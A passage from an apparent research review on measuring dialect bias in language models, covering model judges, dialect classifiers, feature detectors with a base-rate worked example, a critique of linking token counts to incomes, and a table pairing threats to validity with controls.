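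In the 15 pairs where the panel did see a difference, the models usually picked the reply the panel preferred, so they could recognise a real difference. But they also found differences where the experts saw none. A judge like this would exaggerate small differences between dialect and SAE replies. Researchers could measure this by including pairs that speakers consider equal and counting how often the judge picks a winner.

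### Classifiers and feature detectors

Dialect classifiers label a whole text, and their accuracy can partly reflect lucky guesses. In Oh and colleagues' benchmark, a short dialogue may be valid in several national varieties, and any of them counts as correct. A program that always answered "British" would score 37% on one-turn dialogues and 26% on eight-turn ones. On the version with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters scored lower than this program would. If a researcher uses such a model to confirm that a text is authentic Irish English, the result may mostly reflect the model's default answer.

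Feature detectors look for particular forms, such as *ain't* or multiple negation. Kou and colleagues' detectors agreed with the expert panel on 28 of 30 replies to users who had asked for dialect, but were unreliable on ordinary replies. In real requests to a chatbot, the panel confirmed only 3 of the detectors' 18 hits.

The detectors needn't have become worse from one kind of text to the next. The same error rate does far more damage where the feature is rare. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the texts that contain a feature and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. For 10,000 texts, this gives:

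| Share of texts with the feature | Correct hits | False hits | Share of hits that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.12% | 11 | 100 | 10% |

The detector's error rates in this example are invented, but the share of texts in the last row is an estimate from real data. Kou and colleagues checked a sample of hits by hand and estimated that about 0.12% of English opening messages in a large collection of chatbot conversations contain one of the AAE features they audited. A detector that works well on dialect-heavy text can therefore be nearly useless for finding dialect in ordinary chatbot messages.

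The team tested most grammar detectors on sentences from Multi-VALUE, the tool that also generated much of the dialect in their requests. The detectors that passed were at least 99% precise on those sentences, half of which contained the target feature. This is a milder form of the overlap that Han describes, because detectors tuned to a tool's output may miss forms that speakers use but the tool doesn't produce. Some detectors failed even on the tool's own sentences, and the one for a missing *is* or *are* found only 23% of cases.

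The convergence ratio depends on false alarms cancelling out between replies to AAE and SAE requests. The detectors produced similar numbers of hits in the two groups (121 and 146), but subtraction removes only the bias that both groups share. Random variation remains and could hide a small real difference.

### From texts to speakers

A dialect gap is a difference in how a model treats two sets of texts. Claims about speakers also depend on who writes such texts, how often they write them, and what happens when a model gets one wrong.

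Elle takes this step too quickly when it compares token counts with US household incomes. AAE, Appalachian and Chicano English texts need more tokens than SAE texts, and the groups associated with these dialects have below-average incomes. Indian and Singapore English texts need fewer, and the associated immigrant groups have above-average incomes. The paper calls the correspondence striking and suggests that tokenizers could deepen existing inequality.

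The comparison has only five dialects besides SAE, and its income figures aren't specific to speakers of those dialects. Elle uses the median income of all Black households for AAE, although many Black Americans don't speak it. The figure for Indian English is the income of Indian immigrants in the US, although most of its speakers live in India. The token counts come from Multi-VALUE's output, so they depend partly on which words its rules add or delete, and a person's income can't affect how those rules rewrite a sentence.

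How often people write in dialect matters as much as the size of the gap. If accuracy is 3 points lower on messages full of AAE features, someone who writes one message in ten that way loses 0.3 points on average, while someone who always writes that way loses 3. The estimate of 0.12% from real conversations suggests that the audited features are rare in chatbot traffic, but it doesn't show why. AAE speakers may seldom use the chatbot, or they may switch to SAE when they do.

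If people have learned that a chatbot misunderstands their dialect and write to it in SAE instead, the harm becomes harder to measure. Logs of their conversations will show no gap in accuracy, even though they have to do extra work that SAE speakers don't. A test with questions rewritten in their dialect can reveal the fault they are avoiding, but not how many people avoid it or how much they mind.

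A study could recruit dialect speakers and have them write each of their own requests twice, once as they would to a friend and once as they would to a chatbot. Comparing the replies each person gets would show whether their dialect affects the help they receive, and comparing the two versions of each request would show how much they already adapt. The speakers could also try again after a bad reply, as people do in practice, which would distinguish a brief misunderstanding from a lasting failure to complete the task.

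### Threats and controls

The table pairs each threat with a control. Earlier sections examined three of these threats: uneven swearing, rule errors that build up across a sentence, and reward scores that shift with the prompt.

| What could produce a false dialect gap or hide a real one | Control | Result that would support a claim about dialect |
|---|---|---|
| The rewrite changed the right answer | Speakers solve the dialect version without seeing the original | The gap remains on items where they reach the original answer |
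| Any new wording lowers scores | An SAE paraphrase that changes as much as the dialect version | Dialect costs more than the paraphrase |
| Any unpredictable text lowers scores | Noise and a consistent invented error, both with similar perplexity | Dialect costs more than either |
| The dialect version is more casual or contains more swearing | A casual SAE version with the same swear words | The gap remains |
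| Rule errors build up across a sentence | Versions that speakers have corrected, and tests of single features | The gap remains in corrected text |
| The tokenizer breaks up dialect words | Single-character input, and twin models trained with different tokenizers | The gap stays about the same |
| The scorer counts forms that the tool produces | Features withheld from the tool, plus a measure without a feature list | Both measures show the same pattern |
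| Reward scores shift with the prompt | The same prompt for both replies | The reward model still prefers one variety |
| A model judge misreads dialect or invents differences | Speakers' ratings in each variety, including pairs they consider equal | The judge errs equally often in both varieties |
| A detector flags standard text or misses dialect | Expert checks of hits and misses in the kind of text under study | The difference remains after correction for errors |
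| The test texts don't resemble what speakers write | Speakers' own requests, each written in both varieties | The same people get worse help in dialect |
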